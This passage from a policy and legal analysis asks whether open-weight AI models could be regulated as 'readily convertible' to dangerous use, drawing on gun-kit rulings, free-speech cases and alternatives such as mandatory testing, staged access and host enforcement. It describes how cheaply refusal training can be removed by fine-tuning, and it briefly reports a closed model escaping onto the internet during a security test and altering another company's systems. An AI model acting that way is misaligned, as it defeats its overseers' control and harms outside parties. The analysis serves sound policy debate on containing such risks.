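The test budget should also allow for removal getting cheaper over time. Nobody knows how fast costs will fall, but if they halved every year, a finding meant to last three years would require a budget eight times larger, or $800,000. A shorter-lived finding with regular retests would be cheaper, but a retest could change only the developer's future duties, because the old copies would already be public.

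### Would a threshold separate models?

A threshold based only on removal cost would separate very few of today's models. Anyone with a modest budget can remove refusal training, so a threshold of either $1,000 or $100,000 would cover nearly every model that relies on it. Models without safeguards would fall below any threshold.

Filtered models are the only group for which the dollar threshold might matter. If nobody has published suitable data, an attacker might need to spend from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $200,000. Such a model would probably pass a $10,000 test. With the tenfold margin it could go either way, and with the allowance for three years it would probably fail. The result would then depend more on the regulator's choice of margin than on anything the developer had done.

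Most results would depend on the capability requirement. By OpenAI's account, gpt-oss would not have met it in August 2025, even though the model's refusals were easy to remove. Most small models would not meet it either. But that July, OpenAI had chosen to treat one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, some have probably reached a similar level since then.

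A test isn't necessarily too broad because it catches nearly all of the strongest open-weight models, just as a gun law isn't necessarily too broad because it covers every starter gun. If the altered models can all give real help with a biological weapon, they all deserve attention. But "readily" would then add little to the test, because the regulator could get almost the same result by testing every powerful open-weight model with its refusals removed. It would be worth measuring how hard the safeguards are to remove mainly when a developer claims that theirs are harder to remove than most.

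## Would the standard survive a challenge in court?

A developer whose model failed a conversion test could challenge both the result and the rule itself in an American court. It would probably argue that the rule is too vague to follow and that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. In 2026 judges ruled on similar arguments in two gun cases, one about ATF's definition of "readily" and one about computer files for 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, was a plaintiff in both.

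### When is a law too vague?

The Constitution does not let the government punish anyone without due process of law. Courts take this to mean that a law is void for vagueness if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if its standard is so loose that officials can enforce it against whomever they choose.

A law can be fairly imprecise and still survive a vagueness challenge. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the appeals court opinion on gun files, relies on a distinction that the Supreme Court drew in 2008. A law is vague if nobody can say what the government has to prove, but not just because a fact may be hard to prove. If a law banned the sale of any gun kit that a novice can finish within an hour, experts might disagree about whether a particular kit qualified, but the question would be clear. If the law instead banned kits that are "almost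 guns", it would be unclear what the government had to prove.

How clear an AI rule must be depends partly on whether publishing model weights is speech. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's rule that shops needed a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can plan ahead and ask officials what a rule means, and that courts can tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil. But it required more clarity from laws that might deter people from exercising a constitutional right, such as free speech.

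### The older rulings on "readily"

ATF's lawyers defended the 2022 rule by citing earlier gun cases from the Fifth Circuit (*United States v. Campbell*, 1970) and other circuits. Defense Distributed (2025) replied in a brief that ATF had conceded that the *Campbell* court had not considered the question now in dispute. It dismissed the other rulings as a jumble of cases under two different statutes.

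The reply is somewhat persuasive, because a judge who finds that a ten-minute conversion is ready has decided an easy case, which doesn't settle whether the word is clear enough for hard ones. But the older cases do show that "readily" has a core meaning that judges can apply, and Defense Distributed challenged only ATF's rule, not the GCA itself, although the rule is more detailed than the statute. The company argued that the added detail made the standard less clear, because nobody could tell how the factors worked together.

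Much of this argument came from Judge Andrew Oldham's separate opinion when the Fifth Circuit ruled against ATF in 2023. Defense Distributed also compared the rule with a sentencing law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). That law required judges to imagine an "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The company argued that ATF, too, has to imagine an ordinary case of somebody finishing a gun at home.

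The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in *Johnson* the justices said they did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a loose standard to real conduct. An ATF examiner can test a real frame rather than imagine one, by giving it to a novice with a drill and timing the work.

### *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*

After the Supreme Court upheld ATF's authority to issue the rule, the case went back to Judge Reed O'Connor in Fort Worth. In April 2026 ATF announced that it planned to amend the rule, and most of the parties asked O'Connor to wait, according to their *Joint Status Report* (2026). Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, chose to continue the case.

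The challengers won on both of their constitutional claims. Judge O'Connor held that ATF's definitions violate the Second Amendment and are void for vagueness under the Fifth. Reports of the date differ because he signed the opinion on August 17 and entered final judgment the next day, as Cat Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026) explains.

O'Connor objected that the rule is vague because ATF's eight factors are open-ended and there is no firm threshold for weighing them. He concluded that the test comes down to "guesswork and intuition" (quoted by Josh C in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*). He made the same objection to "clearly identifiable", the phrase ATF uses to separate raw material from an unfinished gun part. He also found that ATF had too much discretion, writing that the decision "is left to the subjective determination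 of the ATF" (quoted in The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules*, 2026).

The plaintiffs drew some of their best arguments from ATF's own classifications. According to Defense Distributed, the agency treated partly finished pistol frames as firearms but not rifle receivers that sellers described as equally complete. The agency also said it could not classify the company's G80 pistol products without physical samples, even though it had the full specifications and 3D models. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, a seller with only a digital design could hardly be expected to know how ATF would classify the product.

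The injunction stops the government from enforcing the two definitions only against Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation, and the foundation's current and future members. It covers only Defense Distributed's M1911 frames and its G80 build kit, unfinished receiver and grip module. Everyone else still has to follow the rule. O'Connor also rejected three claims that ATF had violated the federal statute on how agencies make rules.

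Eric Tirschwell of Everytown Law called the decision "egregiously wrong" and argued that the Supreme Court had already made clear that the GCA covers most of these kits. This doesn't answer the vagueness point because, as Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) points out, the justices decided only whether ATF had the authority to make the rule. The government argued, more relevantly, that a seller in doubt can ask ATF to classify a product.

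Tirschwell expected a prompt appeal, while Gun Owners of America urged the Justice Department not to file one. The government normally has 60 days after final judgment to appeal, which in this case meant until October 19. The August reports record no appeal. Even without an appeal, the decision would not bind other judges. Freeman Law's *Why Form 4 Still Applies After the Texas NFA Injunction* (2026), which is about a different Texas gun case, explains that the government can lose in one district and still argue the same issue elsewhere.

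### What carries over to AI

The Second Amendment half of the ruling does not help a company that publishes a chatbot, because it concerns a right to make guns. O'Connor relied on a long American tradition of people making their own guns. He rejected the government's comparison with early laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, because those laws were meant to prevent accidents.

The vagueness argument might also apply to AI. If a regulator copied ATF's eight factors, developers could repeat O'Connor's objection almost word for word and add others. Gun sellers at least know that the law covers anything as easy to convert as a starter gun, but AI developers have no such example and no fifty years of cases to guide them. Safeguards can also become easier to remove after a model's release, so a fair rule would have to judge the model by the methods available when it came out.

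The government would also have an advantage that ATF lacked, because a rule for companies that train large models regulates business, and courts allow business regulations to be somewhat less precise. Defense Distributed argued that ATF did not deserve this leeway because its rule affects a fundamental right and applies to ordinary people as well as companies. An AI developer could make the same argument only if publishing weights is also a constitutional right.

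Vagueness would be a problem for hosting sites too. Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means*, points out that under a New York law on blocking 3D printers from making guns, printer companies may have to write software that enforces legal categories courts are still arguing over. Engineers at a site like Hugging Face would have the same difficulty if the site had to screen uploads for readily convertible models.

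### Sellers who could not have known

In his *VanDerStok* concurrence, Justice Kavanaugh accepted that ATF could regulate some gun kits, but he worried that the line was "not entirely clear" when the penalties include prison. He thought the Gun Control Act's requirements about what a seller must have known partly addressed this concern.

A seller who ignores the rules on licenses, records or serial numbers commits a crime only if he acts "willfully", which means he knew his conduct was unlawful. For background checks, the government has to prove only that he acted "knowingly", which generally means he knew the facts. Suppose a man sells a kit he knows a novice can finish in half an hour, but he sincerely believes kits are legal. He has not willfully broken the serial number rule, but he could still be guilty of skipping a background check.

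Kavanaugh thought that a seller in this position might have a due process defense. The government's lawyer had told the justices that the government would "likely" not bring such a case, and Kavanaugh expected it to act accordingly. That assurance gives sellers some protection, but a later administration might decide to bring such a case.

Justice Sotomayor called the worry unfounded. She argued that gun companies already need a license and know the Gun Control Act well, and that some kit sellers were trying to get around it. Her argument is more convincing for Polymer80's kit, which the Court had just examined, than for a product that takes three hours and an unusual tool to convert.

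An AI rule that punished only willful violations would protect a developer that honestly misjudged its model. It could also reward developers for not testing altered copies, because they could then more easily claim not to have known the copies were unsafe. The rule would therefore need a separate duty to test.

### How to make the rule safer

A numerical threshold would help most. If the law gives an expert team a fixed budget, such as $100,000 and four weeks, people may still argue about whether a particular team tried hard enough, but under the 2008 distinction that is a problem of proof. The threshold would also prevent the regulator from approving one company's model and blocking another's with the same result.

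Advance rulings would help give developers fair notice if the regulator had to issue them. Defense Distributed pointed out that ATF does not have to answer a request for classification. An answer applies only to the item submitted and can lapse if the seller changes the accessories or the marketing. AI regulators could do better because every copy of a released model is identical, so one ruling could cover them all. They could also set a deadline for answering and promise not to penalize a developer that relied on the answer. But a ruling process does little to prevent arbitrary enforcement if officials have no firm standard to apply, as Defense Distributed also argued.

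Courts would require less clarity if the penalties were civil, though a fine large enough to close a small developer might seem much like a criminal punishment. Civil penalties and a knowledge requirement both reduce the harm that an unclear line does to people acting in good faith. Neither makes the line clearer, so a regulator that adopted them without a threshold would still be open to O'Connor's criticism.

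### The Third Circuit on gun files

In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute certain digital files to people in the state who have no license to manufacture guns. The law covers files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed publishes such files, including one for a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation sued, and the Third Circuit ruled against them on February 12, 2026.

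The company argued that "may be used" was too vague, because one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for the court, disagreed, reasoning that New Jersey's law covers a narrow group of files and that whether a file can program a printer is a factual question that doesn't depend on anyone's skill. A "readily convertible" standard would depend on how easily someone can convert a model, so a regulator could use Krause's reasoning only by specifying who does the conversion and with what resources.

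Krause held that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". She quoted a scholar's point that kicking someone in the shins communicates an idea, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. To decide whether code is covered, a court has to consider its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates.

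Krause also reread three older decisions often cited for the idea that code is speech. In *Bernstein* (1999), the Ninth Circuit protected a professor's encryption program in source code, the form that programmers write and read, because cryptographers used such code to exchange ideas and check each other's work. The court later withdrew that opinion. In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further, protecting source code in general and comparing it to a musical score. In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld a law against distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did.

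Krause rejected the comparison with music. A score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something without expressing anything to anyone.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files contained or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add the details. The court therefore never decided whether gun files are speech. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026) makes the result sound more final than it was. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code.

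Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to settle the conflict with *Junger*. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that the code is speech and considers its function only when weighing the government's reasons for the law. Under Krause's approach, anyone seeking protection must show an expressive use before the government has to justify the law. The petition also asks whether the case belongs in Texas instead of New Jersey, so the justices could take it and spend much of their time on procedure. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, lists September 11 as New Jersey's deadline to respond.

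### Are weights speech?

Krause wrote about gun files, so applying her test to weights involves some guesswork. Each of her considerations gives both sides something to argue.

| Consideration | For protecting weights | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical form | Experts can open the weights and study them | They are billions of numbers that nobody reads like source code |
| Use | Researchers alter them to learn how models work | Most people download them to run the model |
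| Sender and recipient | One developer shares work with others | The numbers direct a computer |
| Purpose | Publication lets others check a scientific claim | Publication supplies a working product |
| Message | The model will give answers its developer shaped | Nobody can name the idea that a particular number expresses |

The case for protection is strongest when researchers publish a model as part of an argument, as with the *Deep Ignorance* models. Rosati and colleagues could dispute the claim about filtered data only because they had the weights to experiment on, much as cryptographers in *Bernstein* needed each other's code. A company that releases a model mainly as a free product has a weaker case. Because Krause's test depends on context, a court might protect one release and not the other even if the files were technically alike.

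Defense Distributed also argued that its files are "mere information stores" that do nothing until somebody adds software, a printer and materials. Weights don't run by themselves either. But Krause did not accept that all information is speech. She noted that courts treat aeronautical charts as products, despite the information in them, because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass. Many people use chatbots in a similar way. A restriction on weights would also leave developers free to publish papers about their models.

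Even if weights are speech, a restriction on them could be lawful. In *Corley* the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which allows a law that serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing biological attacks is an important purpose.

However, a developer could make a good argument that a language model is dangerous because of the information it gives people, whereas a DVD program unlocks a disc and a printer file produces an object. A rule that singles out models for that information looks a lot like regulation of content, which courts judge much more strictly. The government could answer that it measures practical help with building a weapon, not opinions the model expresses. That answer is easier to accept for a model that designs DNA sequences than for a chatbot, so specialized biology models may be easier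 to regulate.

### Would a ban on release be a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops someone from speaking, as opposed to a penalty afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit held that requiring the professor to get a government license before publishing his encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, but it later withdrew the opinion. The Third Circuit left the question undecided in the gun-file case.

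The rule against prior restraints matters here only if model weights are speech. If they are, a law that requires official approval before release closely resembles the licensing requirement in *Bernstein*. A law that punishes developers after they release a readily convertible model is not a prior restraint in the usual sense, even though the threat of punishment may stop a release. A requirement to test a model and report the results before release falls in between, because it delays publication but gives no official the power to forbid it.

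This puts the two constitutional objections in conflict. Advance rulings make a vague rule fairer, but if a developer must have one before it can publish, the ruling becomes a license. A voluntary system would avoid this, because developers could either ask for a ruling or publish at their own risk. The government's best argument for compulsory approval is that a developer who publishes without a ruling may be wrong, and a fine would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

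A court that accepted this argument would probably still insist on safeguards like those the Supreme Court imposed on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), including a prompt decision and quick review by a judge. It would also want definite criteria for refusing approval, and eight factors with no weights or threshold would be very unlikely to qualify.

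## What would classification achieve, and what are the alternatives?

A "readily convertible" label has an effect only through the duties that come with it. Under the Gun Control Act, these are mainly licenses, serial numbers, records and background checks, which suit a business that sells one object at a time better than a developer that publishes a file anyone can copy.

### Gun duties and their counterparts

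| Gun duty | Nearest counterpart for a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's license | Registration of developers that publish powerful models | Well, for developers the law can reach |
| Serial number | A digital fingerprint of the file | Poorly, because all copies share it and changing one weight changes it |
| Sales records | The hosting site's download log | Poorly, because the log misses every later copy |
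| Background check | An identity check before each download | Poorly, unless everyone who passes the check keeps the file private |
| Advance approval under the NFA | Government approval before release | Well, but only once for each model |

A serial number helps police trace a gun, but a model's fingerprint can only show which model somebody has, not where they got it. A person who planned an attack with a model may also leave no copy for police to find. A regulator could use download logs mainly to measure how fast a model was spreading in its first days.

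Background checks would be the hardest measure to apply to open models. The nearest equivalent is a "know your customer" rule, which requires a company to verify who its users are. An article on export controls in the law and policy journal Just Security objected that such checks would end up "destroying the core of open access". That description is fair, because an open-weight model is by definition one that anyone can download.

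Identity checks are difficult even for a company that runs its own models. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

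In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A developer that had published its model's weights could obey such an order only for the copies on its own servers, not for copies others had downloaded.

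So the duties that carry over are the ones a developer can perform before release.

### Testing, a license, staged access or a ban

A duty to test is the least demanding option. The developer or an outside laboratory would measure what an altered copy of the model can do and report the result while the developer can still decide not to release it. This suits a regulator who is unsure how dangerous a model is, but it doesn't stop a developer from publishing after a bad result.

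The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system by requiring approval before a model's release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. None of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could add its own conversion test.

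However, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that the administration's voluntary review program apparently excluded open-weight models. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. If the closed model needed testing, the open one needs it more, because Meta will not be able to withdraw it once the weights are public.

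Staged access is a compromise between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers of models above a safety threshold could let only vetted researchers download the weights, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other users could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't let them download the weights. This would preserve much research and give security teams a head start. But it costs money to run, and a single leak would make the weights public.

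Hardly anyone in the 2026 debate defends banning all open-weight models. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in July that the company had never advocated such a ban. MacCarthy calls the idea "terrible", but he would ban individual models that fail a safety assessment, because otherwise the assessment could not be enforced. Classification could lead to this narrower kind of ban, which would depend on what a particular model can do.

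### Can the law reach the files?

American law can require American companies to test a model before they publish it, but it has much less power to compel Moonshot, which is in Beijing. The government could make testing a condition of selling in the US market, as MacCarthy proposes, but a developer that gives its weights away may not need to sell anything there.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reviews the usual tools for dealing with foreign companies, which work poorly on models that anyone can download. Putting a company on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of restricted foreign parties, limits what Americans may export to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its model. Freely published software mostly falls outside the export rules anyway. A ban under emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on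 when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, also doubts that a download ban would be lawful. She points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. One law, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a broader restriction, an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

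The main disagreement is about hosting. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that people still have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all four. He compares the objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, an argument that has not stopped other countries from banning guns.

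Among MacCarthy's examples, pirated films and child abuse images are closer to open models than guns are. They are also files, so someone can share them and still have a copy, while a smuggler who sells a gun no longer has it. Laws against these films and images have pushed much of the material off mainstream sites without eliminating it.

Peng is right about small models, which fit on a laptop. The largest ones are less portable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would take about 11 hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection and need at least seven H100s to run at normal speed. Few people own that many, so most would have to rent them from a cloud provider, which could refuse. To do so, the provider would have to know what its customers run, and many customers pay for privacy. A customer could also go to a provider abroad.

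The value of partial enforcement depends on who the dangerous users are. A state or a well-organized terrorist group would find another copy. Amodei makes a similar point in arguing against a ban on US businesses using Chinese models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". But hazardous capability helps novices most, and a novice is more likely than an expert to give up when the obvious download page is gone. Host enforcement would therefore reduce the number of people with a dangerous model, probably by a lot, but the most dangerous users might still get one.

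It would also be easier to defend in court than a ban on downloading. Stout, who opposes restricting open models, still thinks that rules aimed at services and transactions have the best chance of surviving a court challenge. Large hosts have transactions that a rule could cover. For example, the license for Moonshot's Kimi K3 model requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Sharma.

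No rule does much about copies people have already downloaded. Congress could make possession illegal, but police would have to search private computers to find the files. Late removal is slow and expensive even for physical equipment, which stays where it was installed. Sharma recalls that Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese telecom equipment from rural American networks. The approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later.

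### What open release provides

Researchers have the clearest case for open weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Outsiders can study and modify open models much more freely than closed ones. Most of the measurements of how hard it is to remove safeguards, including the tampering tests on Llama and Qwen, could not have been made through an app.

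Companies care more about price and control. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July, argues that startups, universities and public bodies can build on open models without paying top prices for every task, and that customers can avoid being locked into one supplier. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. OpenAI and Google joined days later, according to Masnick (2026), a critic of restrictions who writes for the technology site Techdirt. Nvidia isn't a neutral advocate, because it sells the chips that open models run on.

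The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made the same case to lawmakers about costs in December, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. Its chief executive, Espinel (2026), had written in August that business customers expect to choose between open and closed models. Companies told CDT that suppliers of closed models change versions and terms so often that keeping a product working is hard, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep using the same version for years.

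The competition argument has limits. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) find in *Open-Access AI* that open weights are less open than open-source software. Programmers can develop an open-source project in a new direction, but without the training data they can only adjust a model like Llama, not rebuild it, so they still depend on Meta for the next version. Meta's license for Llama 3.2 also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models, so they had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software.

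Security is the most disputed benefit. The signers of the industry letter accept that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas a free model running locally could check for scam emails or review logs. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, published the bug-finding systems from its AI security competition as open source.

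Amodei doubts that open access generally helps defenders more than attackers, and biology is his main example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even if everything went well. The signers' argument is much stronger for software, where a company can patch millions of computers in a day.

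A standard that covered only models with a hazardous capability would preserve most of these benefits. CDT quotes a Dell executive who said customers were asking why they should pay for a very large model that knew little about their business when a much smaller open one might do. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". The benefits lost would be those of the most capable models, which researchers and security teams also have the most to gain from accessing.

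### What a new model adds

Marginal risk is the danger that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. In its comments to the government, CDT applied this comparison to open models, using closed models and the internet as the baseline. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, blocking a new one protects nobody and makes its legitimate users worse off.

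One company can make another's caution pointless, which is a serious objection to classifying models one at a time. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 did better than Opus 4 on a general set of benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous.

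However, the argument can excuse a long series of releases. Suppose ten models appear in turn and each gives novices 10 percent more help than the one before. No single release looks important, but the tenth model gives about 2.6 times as much help as whatever was available at the start (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). Comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date would avoid this.

The argument also assumes that others will keep publishing their models. Sharma reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on the weights of its own companies' most advanced models. If it imposed them, the next powerful American release might have no foreign equivalent, and its marginal risk would rise even though the model itself was the same. A regulator should therefore use marginal risk to judge how much a restriction would achieve today, and be ready to revise that judgment as the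 available alternatives change.

### Better safeguards or fewer releases?

Supporters of a conversion standard hope that developers will compete to build safeguards that last. Whether they would depends on the penalty for failing. A developer may accept a public test report, but a ban would force it to find a safeguard that passes, cut the capability out of the model, or keep the weights private.

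A developer can filter dangerous biology out of the training data with little downside, and the filtered model might pass a conversion test. Hacking is harder to filter out because the knowledge needed to break into a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair one. A developer could hardly remove the hacking knowledge and still have a good coding model. Since no known safeguard reliably survives tampering, a strict standard would probably end the open release of the strongest coding models, at least in the United States.

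Users might then switch to Chinese models. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world toward Chinese models, because most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train their own. The think tank Brookings published a comparison with electric cars, where steep tariffs kept Chinese cars out of the United States while they took over markets elsewhere. Both points show that one country's ban would improve safety less than it seems to, though not that a dangerous model is safe to publish.

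The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation advancing in Congress to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. A standard that ended most American releases would work directly against that legislation.

A regulator could keep the incentive to build durable safeguards, and lose less, by giving lighter duties to developers who pass. A model with durable safeguards might need only a short notice before release, while one that failed would need outside testing and perhaps a period of staged access. The regulator would refuse release only if a model gave real help with mass killing. Developers would gain from each improvement, even if their safeguards were still imperfect.

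### Regulating the conversion tool

A law can classify the part that converts a gun instead of the gun itself. The NFA also does this, because its definition of a machine gun includes any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into one. A Glock switch is therefore legally a machine gun, even if its owner has no pistol.

The counterpart for AI would be a program made only to remove a model's refusals. Such programs have done much to make removal easy, so taking them off the main code-sharing sites would make removing refusals harder again for casual users. Developers could keep publishing models, and the government would not have to judge how easily each one can be converted.

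The main weakness is that people can also convert models with ordinary fine-tuning software. Dombrowski and colleagues needed only about 50 examples to do so. Because this software has thousands of legitimate uses, a clause limited to tools made "solely and exclusively" for conversion would not cover it. A broader clause would cover the normal way of adapting a model to a new task.

The ban on Glock switches is also discouraging, because it did not stop people from printing them at home, and copying a program is even easier. The developer of one removal tool told NPR, in the story Michigan Public republished, that he was already working to keep it available in case hosting sites take altered models down. He fears that those who have unrestricted models will keep power permanently if everyone else is denied them.

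A tool ban would also need an exemption for testers, since a regulator can't find out what an altered model can do unless somebody is allowed to alter it. Such a ban has few prominent backers, and neither Amodei's statement nor the industry letter proposes one.

### Regulating the converted model

A law could instead punish people who make or distribute dangerous altered models. Britain is taking this approach with AI tools for generating sexual images of children. Whoever removes the safeguards would be responsible, and the original developer would not have to predict what others will do with its weights.

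Some of those people are easy to find. Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models under its users' account names. Some companies also sell altered models. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a California startup sells a version of a Chinese model without many of its usual safeguards. A law on distribution would cover both the startup and Hugging Face.

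Regulation would have to leave most altered models alone, because many are too weak to be dangerous and others are useful to novelists, security researchers or police trainers. A regulator couldn't feasibly test every altered copy, but it could test each powerful original once with its refusals removed. If that test showed that the model gave real help with serious harm, the regulator could prohibit the distribution of altered copies of the original.

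The main weakness is that the law would apply only after someone had made the dangerous copy, and by then others might have it. A person who altered a model at home and told nobody would be almost impossible to detect. This matters less for fraud or harassment, because police deal with many separate offenses and can deter some of them. After a biological attack, punishing the person who published the model would do little to make up for the harm.

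Several people support parts of this approach. MacCarthy wants hosts and cloud companies to block models that have failed an assessment, and the law could extend this to altered models. The industry letter favors protections against "real and demonstrated harms", and an offense based on a dangerous altered model is closer to that than a limit on release. Stout would rather require companies that provide access to models to watch for abuse, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. That works for a model on a company's servers but not for one on somebody's own computer.

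### Regulating hazardous capability

The simplest alternative is to drop the word "readily" and ask only what a model can do. Testers would remove the model's refusals, train it further if necessary, and measure how much it could help someone cause serious harm. If the help exceeded a fixed level, the duties would apply, however much effort the developer had put into safeguards.

This would classify most of today's models the same way as a conversion standard would, but nobody would have to choose a budget, imagine what a hobbyist could do or estimate how quickly removal will get cheaper. Filtering training data would still lower a model's score if it worked, meaning that the model never learned the material and couldn't easily be taught it.

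Anthropic supports something close to this. Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend). He would use the tests to determine whether open release adds risk and whether safeguards can reduce it. MacCarthy also wants the same testing for open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues would make each step toward openness depend on demonstrated safety, and Sharma considers inspecting both open and closed models a reasonable policy.

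Masnick is unconvinced, and in the headline of his July article he accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it could gain if release became harder for its rivals. Amodei denies that he aims to protect the company from competition, and he notes that recent industry proposals for testing would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. His motive matters less than where the threshold is set, because a low threshold would burden small developers who pose little danger, while a high one would affect only a few companies.

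Ignoring safeguards altogether would be unfair to developers of closed models, who can still maintain their safeguards after release. A sensible rule would count the safeguards a developer still controls and disregard those it releases with the weights.

The main weakness of a pure capability test is that it gives developers of open-weight models little reason to invent a safeguard that works while the model still has dangerous knowledge. This matters little at present, because nobody has shown that such a safeguard works against a full range of attacks. It would matter more if somebody did, since the law would treat a model whose safeguard withstood a million-dollar attack the same as one whose safeguard failed in nine minutes.
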